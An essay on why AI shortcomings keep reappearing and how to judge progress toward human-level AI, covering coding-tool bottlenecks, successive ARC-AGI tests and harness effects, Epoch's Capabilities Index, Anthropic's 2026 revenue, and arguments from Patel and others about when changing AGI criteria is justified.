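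The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes that Moravec's paradox can predict which problems will be hard for AI. He thinks it describes which problems researchers find worth working on. Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or to attempt tasks that are hopeless for both. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes that pattern look like a general rule.

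Recent results only partly fit the paradox. Kelly and colleagues found that most of the best models' remaining mistakes on elementary questions were failures of visual perception, which does fit. But Waymo's cars see and move well enough to carry passengers half a million times a week, and METR's staff found language models poor at scoring philosophical arguments, a very recent and abstract skill. The paradox helps explain why people overlook certain abilities, but it is much less useful for predicting which deficit AI developers will fix next.

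### Bottlenecks

A deficit can also become more conspicuous without anyone discovering anything. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of a job and does that part *k* times faster than before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the AI's part now takes *p*/*k*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The rest therefore accounts for this share of the new total:

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

For a job that used to take 100 hours, of which AI takes over 90, the figures are:

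| Speed of the AI's part | Hours on the AI's part | Hours on the rest | Total hours | Share taken by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 92% |

If AI speeds up only the steps that take up a fraction *p* of a job's time, the whole job can't go more than 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, however fast the AI becomes. When *p* is 90%, the limit is ten times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

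The rest of the job takes ten hours in every row, so when its share of a worker's time rises from a tenth to nine tenths, the whole job has shrunk by 89%. The worker may well feel that AI has left all the real work undone, because most of the remaining work is of this kind, but there is no more of it than before.

The table also gives a reason to expect people to try hard to remove the bottleneck. Before AI, eliminating the last ten hours would have shortened the job by a tenth. In the bottom row, it would cut the job from 10.9 hours to less than one. Fixing the same deficit has become far more valuable, though that doesn't make it easier.

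### Writing software and releasing it

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The tools span three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone on a task and return the result for review.

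The study compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who hadn't. The comparison developer's figures come from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, which would make any tool look good, so the comparison developer had to be active on the matching date. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

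The estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tool were as follows:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, which the study measures mainly by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The increase shrinks most sharply between lines of code and files. It clearly shrinks again between pull requests and projects, where the agents' own work stops and people have to do the rest.

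Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching amount of human effort, and above 1 it could largely make up for a shortage. If σ is this elasticity, and a 1% increase in code would at first raise the next stage's output by θ%, then even an unlimited supply of code multiplies that output by at most

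$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With θ = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the limit is about 2.2. This is much lower than the tenfold limit in the 100-hour example because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, while the worker in the example can spend the hours she saves on the next job. Developers can also reallocate some of the time they save, so the model probably overstates the bottleneck.

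The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 has other possible causes. AI may write longer code to do the same thing, and developers may put more into each release, in which case counting releases would understate their output. The figures average each developer's percentage change, so somebody who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as a busy professional who doubled hers. The release figure also comes from a much smaller group, since most developers had made no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool. The main results cover only public projects, with tools adopted by the end of 2025.

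Demirer and colleagues also looked at final output in app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four stores they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the data don't show which.

Other estimates of the first stage are far lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analysed 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US, which raised code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% is an effect on output in general, whereas the 180% applies to people who had chosen to adopt the most advanced tools. The size of the gain from AI is uncertain, but the finding that it shrinks on the way to users comes from comparing stages within one study, so it doesn't depend on the 180% being exactly right.

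### When a solution removes a requirement

Solving a problem can also shorten the list of abilities thought necessary to solve it. If people believe that a task requires some difficult ability, and a machine then does the task without it, they can cross that ability off. Machines mastered chess decades before human-level AI because chess did not require some of the difficult abilities people had thought it did.

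The same event can make one goal look nearer and another look further away. When GPT-4 passed the biology exam, machines could answer biology questions sooner than most people had expected. But anyone who had treated the exam as a test of scientific reasoning could no longer count a pass as evidence that human-level AI was close.

Which of these matters more depends largely on how many other tasks the new method works for. Suppose that ten tasks in a biologist's job seem to require deep reasoning, and that a system does the first by combining wide knowledge with shallow reasoning. If the same method works for eight of the others, only one task in ten required deep reasoning, and the job is much closer to automation than anyone thought. If it works for none of the others, nine tasks are still out of reach, and the first was a poor guide to how hard they would be. Searching through chess moves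 carried over to very few other tasks. Predicting text has carried over to essays, exams and a great deal of programming, so it would have been a mistake in 2023 to dismiss each of its successes as being as narrow as success at chess.

How much a lack of memory matters also depends on the goal. An employer who wants the accounts done doesn't care whether the system remembers last month or rereads all the files each time, as long as the accounts are right and the cost is acceptable. For a researcher whose definition of human-level AI includes memory, rereading the files does nothing to fix the lack of it.

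Sometimes people remove a requirement by changing the task. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that after one of its cars entered a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on the software. California's new rules let local officials electronically close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), so a car kept away from a fire doesn't need to know how to behave near one. These measures bring a useful taxi service closer, but not a car that can drive wherever a person can. Developers of human-level AI have less room to avoid awkward cases because their goal is so broad.

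### Whether late obstacles are larger or smaller

Systems tend to meet common obstacles early, so the obstacles a system meets only after years of use are likely to be rare, and each accounts for a small share of its failures. Waymo's crash rate has fallen, as one would expect if most late obstacles each caused few failures.

Rare weaknesses can still add up. Suppose a car has ten common weaknesses that each cause a failure once in 100,000 miles, and 1,000 rare ones that each cause a failure once in ten million miles. Each group causes one failure every 10,000 miles. If engineers have to fix the weaknesses one at a time, the first ten fixes can halve the failure rate, but eliminating the remaining failures would take another 1,000. Far fewer fixes would be needed if one improvement could deal with hundreds of rare weaknesses at once.

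Even a common obstacle can turn up late, because a system may not meet it until it is good enough to work where the obstacle occurs. Roadworks are common on freeways, but Waymo's cars could start having trouble with them there only once the company let them onto freeways. The problem stopped the whole freeway service twice within seven months, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from it. Language models could similarly run into common obstacles for the first time when they take on jobs that last months.

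Developers also tend to fix the easy problems first, so those that remain for years are probably harder than average. For example, Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, a problem that was neither new nor especially rare. Waymo thought it had fixed this with a software update in late 2025, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after the update.

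## Why new tests make capable systems look weak again

Waymo's cars met new obstacles when the company let them onto freeways, whereas language models often meet new obstacles because someone has built a test from tasks they fail. Once the best systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, so researchers write a harder one. Systems that looked almost perfect on the old test score close to zero on the new one, even though the systems haven't changed. Developers then work on the new weakness, scores climb, and researchers need another test.

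Combined scores can drop for the same reason. The firm Artificial Analysis merges several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which it revises from time to time. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index around its launch in September 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Astra's score on version 5 of the index as 57, two points behind the leading model. Anyone who compared the two numbers without noticing the revision would think Astra had got slightly worse.

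### What a first score leaves out

Suppose human-level AI means being able to do 1,000 tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest, and a system can do only the first 600. Test designers want tasks it fails, so they choose tasks 601 to 700, and the system scores zero. It would score zero whether the full list had 700 tasks or 10,000, because the designers chose only tasks just beyond its reach.

Later scores are more informative. If the hardest task the system can do gets harder by *v* a year, and the test's tasks are spread evenly over a range of width *w*, its score after *t* years is *vt*/*w*, up to a maximum of 100%. If the system can do 690 tasks after one year and scores 90%, an observer knows that it is gaining about 90 tasks a year. With 1,000 tasks on the full list, the remaining 310 would take about three and a half years at that pace, but with 10,000 the rest would take more than a century.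 The rate therefore doesn't establish the remaining distance, but it does show that developers can make progress on such tasks, even though a score of zero can easily suggest otherwise.

Chance can exaggerate the rate of improvement on a new test. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, and the designers run it once and keep the 100 or so that it fails. If the same system tries those tasks again, it will pass about 90 of them without having improved. Kelly and colleagues also picked their elementary questions from ones that earlier models had failed, so this effect may partly explain the high scores on *Humanity's First Exam*.

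### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known test that its makers keep replacing. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, so extensive knowledge should be little help. People take about 30 seconds to solve each puzzle.

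Language models made almost no headway for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that the score rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

Chollet was already working on a replacement. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he suggested that o3 might score below 30% on the next test, while a smart person would still score above 95% with no training. (The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that he co-founded to run the tests.) *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the grids but used puzzles that need more reasoning and take people about five minutes each. In some, the rule changes with the context. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% and ordinary people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.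 Chollet was right that o3 would struggle, but ordinary people averaged well below the 95% he had suggested for a smart person.

By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a March 2026 survey, reports a top score of 84.6%, and the top score reportedly reached 92.5% in July. ARC Prize also released a third test in March, and the best score on it was 0.50%.

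| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software (September 2026) |

Anyone who followed only the newest test would have seen the best score fall from above 80% to half a percent in March 2026, during a year of rapid gains. It is more useful to compare how long systems took to score above 85% on each test. They needed five years on the first, at most 16 months on the second and, by the more generous measure, less than six months on the third.

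Some of that acceleration came from increased attention to the benchmark. ARC Prize (2025) described it as relatively obscure before 2024, and said that after o3 nearly everyone in technology had heard of it. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own solutions, millions of times. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the numbers that ARC puzzles assign to colours, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC. The foundation believes this kind of training happened with both earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Gains on them therefore probably overstate how much better the models became at unfamiliar kinds of puzzles.

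### How ARC-AGI-3 scores machines and people

The third test consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both how each game works and how to win it.

For each level that a system completes, the foundation divides a human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 and the system takes 100 actions, the score for the level is (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth one third.

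These rules give little credit for early progress. A system that completed only the first level of every game, a fifth of all the levels, would score 6.7% if it was as efficient as the baseline and 1.7% if it took twice as many actions. A model can therefore learn a fair amount about the games before its score rises noticeably.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it on their first encounter. Even a game that only one person in five can finish would meet that standard 62% of the time. Many of the games were easier than this, with six or more people finishing, but 100% was not a typical person's score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI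 had an interest in a low human figure, but the qualifying rule also suggests an average well below 100%.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

To play a game, a language model needs software, called a harness, that shows it each new grid and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best result as 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory.

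OpenAI had explained the problem in July. The standard harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from the record of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the long record instead of cutting it, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

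The effect was larger still for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored with maximum effort on the standard harness. News reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra was 62.7%.

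ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because a future AGI ought to cope by choosing which notes to keep. The harness is therefore a sensible way to rank models, but much of the apparent deficit at 62.7% came from it. The 99.9% score seems a better guide to the distance from human level, because people taking the test could remember what they had tried two minutes earlier, and OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products.

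A harness can also inflate a model's score. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's near-perfect score is harder to dismiss this way, because it covers 55 games that the foundation doesn't make public, and the memory features weren't designed for games.

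Astra also beat people on the benchmark's best-known measure of efficiency. Using OpenAI's memory features, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than humans even after it could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

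### Chollet's criterion as a measure of distance

Despite this result, ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that saturation wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and accepts that this gap is by definition a moving target.

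In ARC Prize's 2024 post on o3, Chollet wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". As long as people can still create such tasks, researchers can use them to find something to work on. On this view, the purpose of benchmarking is to make a new test each time the old one saturates.

The criterion defines when the goal has been reached, but it is a much weaker measure of how far away the goal is, because it is unmet whether one such task remains or a million. Nobody can observe that such a task is impossible to create, only that designers have stopped finding one, perhaps because they ran out of ideas.

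A criterion based on tasks that regular people find easy can also misjudge when AI has reached human level. Regular people don't find surgery easy, so an AI system could meet the criterion and still be unable to do a surgeon's job. A few strange failures on visual tasks could also leave the criterion unmet long after AI had learned to do nearly all paid work.

A better measure might be how much effort designers need to find a new set of tasks, and how long those tasks stay hard for AI. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and the resulting set stayed hard for less than six months if one accepts the 99.9%. This suggests that short, self-contained puzzles that people can do and AI can't are running out. It provides little evidence about tasks that don't fit into a 90-minute session at a test centre, such as learning a job over several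 months.

ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already associate ARC-AGI-4 with open-ended innovation. Most regular humans don't find innovation easy, so unless quite modest inventions count, a test of it would not meet the half of Chollet's criterion that requires tasks to be easy for them. A low score would then be weaker evidence that AI lacks something ordinary people have.

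### FrontierMath Tier 4

Many other benchmarks are hard for nearly everybody. Tier 4, the most difficult part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, contains mathematics problems at the level of professional research. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems can make a system seem less capable than it is, but the correction explains very little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best system of 2025 got no credit for any of them, its 5% score would equal about 9% of the sound problems, still far below 97.6%.

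Most people would score zero on Tier 4, so the 5% score did not show that AI lacked something a competent human has. The remaining distance still looked long, but the systems covered it in little more than a year. The same result is also little evidence about work outside mathematics, where even a later version of Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Putting many tests on one scale

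Epoch tries to get round the resets with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It gives each system a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the system's score on the benchmark will be about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. Few systems have taken every test, but those that have taken both an old one and a new one show how much harder the new one is. Epoch then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the results together.

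The next table shows the consequences using invented benchmarks. The old test has a difficulty of 130 and the new test 160, and *a* is 0.2 for both.

| Capability | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 88% | 2% |
| 150 | 98% | 12% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 170 | almost 100% | 88% |

Each row is ten points above the last, but progress on the old test seems to stop at about 150. Anyone who then switches to the new test sees the score drop from 98% to 12%. Between 150 and 170, the same steady progress looks like a sudden leap on the new test.

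Epoch's real figures rise from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 the top score has risen by about 15 points a year. It did not dip in March 2026, when the best ARC score fell from above 80% to below 1%.

A single number can hide an uneven profile, as an average of ten abilities does, and like METR's time horizon it has no point that marks human level. A steady climb therefore shows how fast systems are improving, but not how far they still have to go. The index also can't include abilities that nobody has tested. Newman argues in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* that AI systems keep quickly reaching 100% on benchmarks because developers can most easily train them on tasks where success is easy to measure. At the time, he and the specialists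 he consulted knew of no benchmark that required good judgment, insightful writing or continual learning (picking up lasting skills while doing a job).

The formula also makes a reset almost impossible. When every system does badly on a new test, the fit raises the test's estimated difficulty and barely changes the systems' estimated capability. This is right if the test is simply harder. But suppose all current models scored close to zero on a test of learning a job over a month because they lacked an ability that every new employee has. The test would count as just another difficult benchmark in the index, and the models' ratings would barely change.

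## When changing the definition of human-level AI is justified

ARC Prize has twice released a new test after AI systems began to do well on the old one. People who do this are often accused of moving the goalposts, sometimes fairly. But finding out that a test doesn't measure what you care about is a good reason to drop it, even if you find out only because a machine passed it.

Changing the definition of human-level AI is justified when the new criterion is a better test of what the person wanted all along. For example, the owner of a bookkeeping firm might say she will count an AI system as a bookkeeper once it passes the profession's exam. If it passes but can't close the accounts at the end of the month, she might drop the exam and ask for correct monthly accounts instead. She has corrected a bad criterion, because she always wanted her accounts done. Her cousin is certain that no machine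 could be a bookkeeper. When the system passes the exam, he also says a real bookkeeper must close the accounts, and when it closes them, he says a real bookkeeper must care about the client. He is moving the goalposts, because only his verdict stays the same. Both of them make the same demand after the exam, so we can't tell from a single change of criterion which of them is being reasonable.

### The AI effect

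Many AI researchers believe that most people behave like the cousin. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in her book *Machines Who Think* (2004) as an "odd paradox", in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. An older saying, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

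The evidence for this thesis is mostly examples and the recollections of people in the field. Chess is the favourite example, because critics said that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force and without understanding. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI and are now ordinary software features. These examples are real, but people who felt that the public gave their field too little credit picked many of them, and readers can't tell from a list of cases that fit how many don't. Language models are one case that doesn't fit, since most people still call them AI after years of using them.

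The examples also include different kinds of change. Deep Blue's critics described it accurately, and chess had turned out to be a poor proxy for wider ability. During the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" to protect their reputations, which had little to do with how anyone defined intelligence. The AI effect is probably a real habit, and experiments can test it better than anecdotes. But even if the habit is common, a particular change of criterion may be right.

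### Patel's argument

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepted that people who doubt AI often move the goalposts unfairly, but argued that "some amount of goal post shifting is justified". If someone in 2020 had shown him Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, because general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning had seemed to be the obstacles to AGI.

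His next premise is that models have since overcome these obstacles. He then defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and assumes that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Yet AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" (about 10,000 times) too low. He concludes that the models weren't AGI and that his old definition was too narrow.

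The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Patel describes the change as a change of definition, but the goal of automating knowledge work stayed the same. He changed his mind about which abilities would be enough to reach it, as the owner did about the exam.

The premise that models have overcome the old obstacles is the easiest to doubt. A model might reason well for ten minutes but badly over a month, in which case the old list of abilities could have been complete but not yet met. The argument also doesn't establish what is missing. Patel's own candidate is continual learning. In June 2025, he wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast (Patel, 2025). He rated them five out of ten, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve with practice as a person would.

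Patel expects to change his criterion again. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that he would then say AGI needed several more things. He says models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but their usefulness grows only at the slower rate that people with long timelines expect.

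### Revenue in 2026

The most reliable figures for testing this come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before its planned initial public offering. The revenue figures in the next table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). For comparison, The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025.

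| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Annual rate | $40 trillion divided by the annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $0.39 billion | 104,000 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 8,700 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | 2,100 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | 870 |

For Anthropic alone, Patel's factor of 10,000 was about right in 2025, but it fell below 1,000 within months. Including other AI companies' sales would make it even smaller. The annual rates for 2026 are the quarterly figures multiplied by four. Anthropic left the space for its own annual rate blank, as Kahawatungu notes, so the filing doesn't confirm any higher rate the press has quoted for the months since June. The $40 trillion is a company's estimate of economic value, not wages, in a document for investors.

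Patel's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 now looks too cautious. Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and one more increase of that size would take Anthropic alone past $100 billion a year. But Anthropic warned investors that its growth might not be sustainable, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue.

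These figures also count against his summary, at least if revenue measures usefulness. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, which is faster growth than people with long timelines expected. Other evidence fits the summary better. For example, none of the models that Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the research organisation 80,000 Hours, also counts the gap between clean tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

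Revenue is an awkward measure of automation because it depends on price. If knowledge work is worth *W* a year, AI does a share *s* of it, and customers pay a fraction *c* of what people would have cost, then revenue is

$$R = W \times s \times c$$

If *W* is $40 trillion, an AI that did 95% of knowledge work at a hundredth of the human cost would bring in $380 billion a year. That matches the "hundreds of billions" that Patel expected before AGI, although AGI would already have arrived by his definition. At a tenth of the human cost, the same work would bring in $3.8 trillion. Anthropic's rate of $46 billion could mean that its models do about 1% of knowledge work at a tenth of the human cost, or 12% at a hundredth. Both percentages are too high if customers are using AI for work they would never have paid a person to do.

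### Whether companies are just slow to adopt AI

Another objection to Patel is that low revenue reflects slow adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually does half of them. He calls the time between them the diffusion gap, and gives a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. If AI takes a similar amount of time, revenue could stay low for years after AGI arrives, and Patel's test would give the wrong answer throughout.

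Patel calls this explanation "cope". He cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy straight away, and says that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy a good AI worker without the usual risk of a bad hire.

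Patel thinks companies hold back because current models can't learn the details of a particular job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed that it could be done, but argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every such task and every laboratory's way of preparing slides.

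The immigrant comparison is good evidence that most companies could quickly absorb a worker with all of a person's abilities. It is weaker where the law restricts who may do a job, since a foreign surgeon may wait years for a licence however skilled she is. It also doesn't apply to a system that can do 60% of a job, because the employer needs time to reorganise the other 40%.

Anthropic's 2026 sales support Patel's main point. The Tribune reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies can evidently increase their use of AI very fast. But part of the increase may have come from companies belatedly using AI for things older models could already do, so the figure doesn't show how much of the earlier shortfall came from missing ability.

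### What Patel has changed his mind about

In December 2025, Patel expected AGI within "the next decade or two". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. This is a higher standard than automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, so he moved the date earlier even though he had made the goal harder.

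Models' progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade him. By his account, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward) in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are best at, because researchers can often check by experiment whether an idea has worked. Models that are narrowly good at AI research could therefore speed up the development of more general ones. A year earlier he had called almost the same idea "super implausible", because he thought a system without a child's ability to learn wasn't going to discover how to build AGI.

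Patel has hardly changed his view of what current models lack. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said on 24 November that they were still worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. His forecast still moved by years, because he thought he had found a faster way to remove these deficits.

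### The view that AGI is already here

Some people think Patel's argument starts from the wrong definition. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks GPT-4 was already AGI and that he would be moving the goalposts if he denied it. AI researchers adopted the term to distinguish their goal from narrow systems that did one thing, and GPT-4 wasn't narrow. He also claims that GPT-4 did at least as well as a random human on most tasks that a person can describe and complete entirely in text. In his experience, people who pointed to its weaknesses were usually comparing it with experts. For example, it couldn't write a coherent series of novels, but most people can't do that either.

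Others put the date even earlier, at around 2021. They say that in 2010, a system that could play chess and also talk about the game would have counted as AGI, and that nobody then required AGI to do advanced mathematics or replace a programmer. But some people remember the old definition as requiring the ability to learn any job a human could do, and no system in 2021 came close to that.

One person replying to Demski grants that his use of the words is reasonable but says that it doesn't "cut reality at its joints". On this view, humans matter so much because they can keep making technological progress without limit, and the useful term would mark the point at which AI can do the same. Demski agrees that this point is important but would rather call it "transformative AI".

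A different reply is that the original terms were ill defined. The people who coined them assumed that abilities found together in humans would arrive together in machines, so they saw no need to specify which ones mattered. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* cites AI policy researcher Helen Toner for a similar point. She thinks "AGI" was useful in 2006 as a loose term for a distant goal, but today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

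Demski is right that many critics compare AI with experts while claiming to compare it with ordinary people. But a randomly chosen person can usually learn a new job in a few months, and GPT-4 couldn't. His test leaves out this ability to learn because it compares performance on single tasks. So GPT-4 could have met an honest 2014 definition of human-level AI while lacking an ability that nearly every adult has.

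### Four checks on a criterion

Since the owner and her cousin can make the same demand, it helps to examine the criterion itself by checking whether somebody stated it before machines could meet it, whether ordinary humans meet it, whether meeting it predicts anything else, and whether its author says what would satisfy it.

A criterion stated before a machine succeeds can't be an excuse invented afterwards, but one stated later may still be sound. *Summits and Goalposts* gives the example of a student who had formed online friendships with other people. When AI companions appeared, the student noticed for the first time that they had always assumed a friend travelling nearby would want to meet. The student would have felt hurt if a human friend had passed through without a word, so the requirement existed before AI companions did.

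Checking a criterion for human-level AI against ordinary humans reveals requirements that most people would fail. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had not defined it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* sides with neither. It argues that several of the ten requirements Marcus relies on, which come from a bet of his, look more like superintelligence than AGI. Such requirements may be good measures of something, but a system could fail them and still be at human level.

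The check on prediction comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, whose ideas *Summits and Goalposts* applies to AI. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Ptolemy's followers kept adding circles to their model of the heavens, which accounted for old observations but predicted nothing new. A revised criterion for AI should likewise lead to predictions about what else a system that meets it can do. Those predictions may turn out to be false, as did astronomers' later proposal that another unseen planet explained Mercury's orbit.

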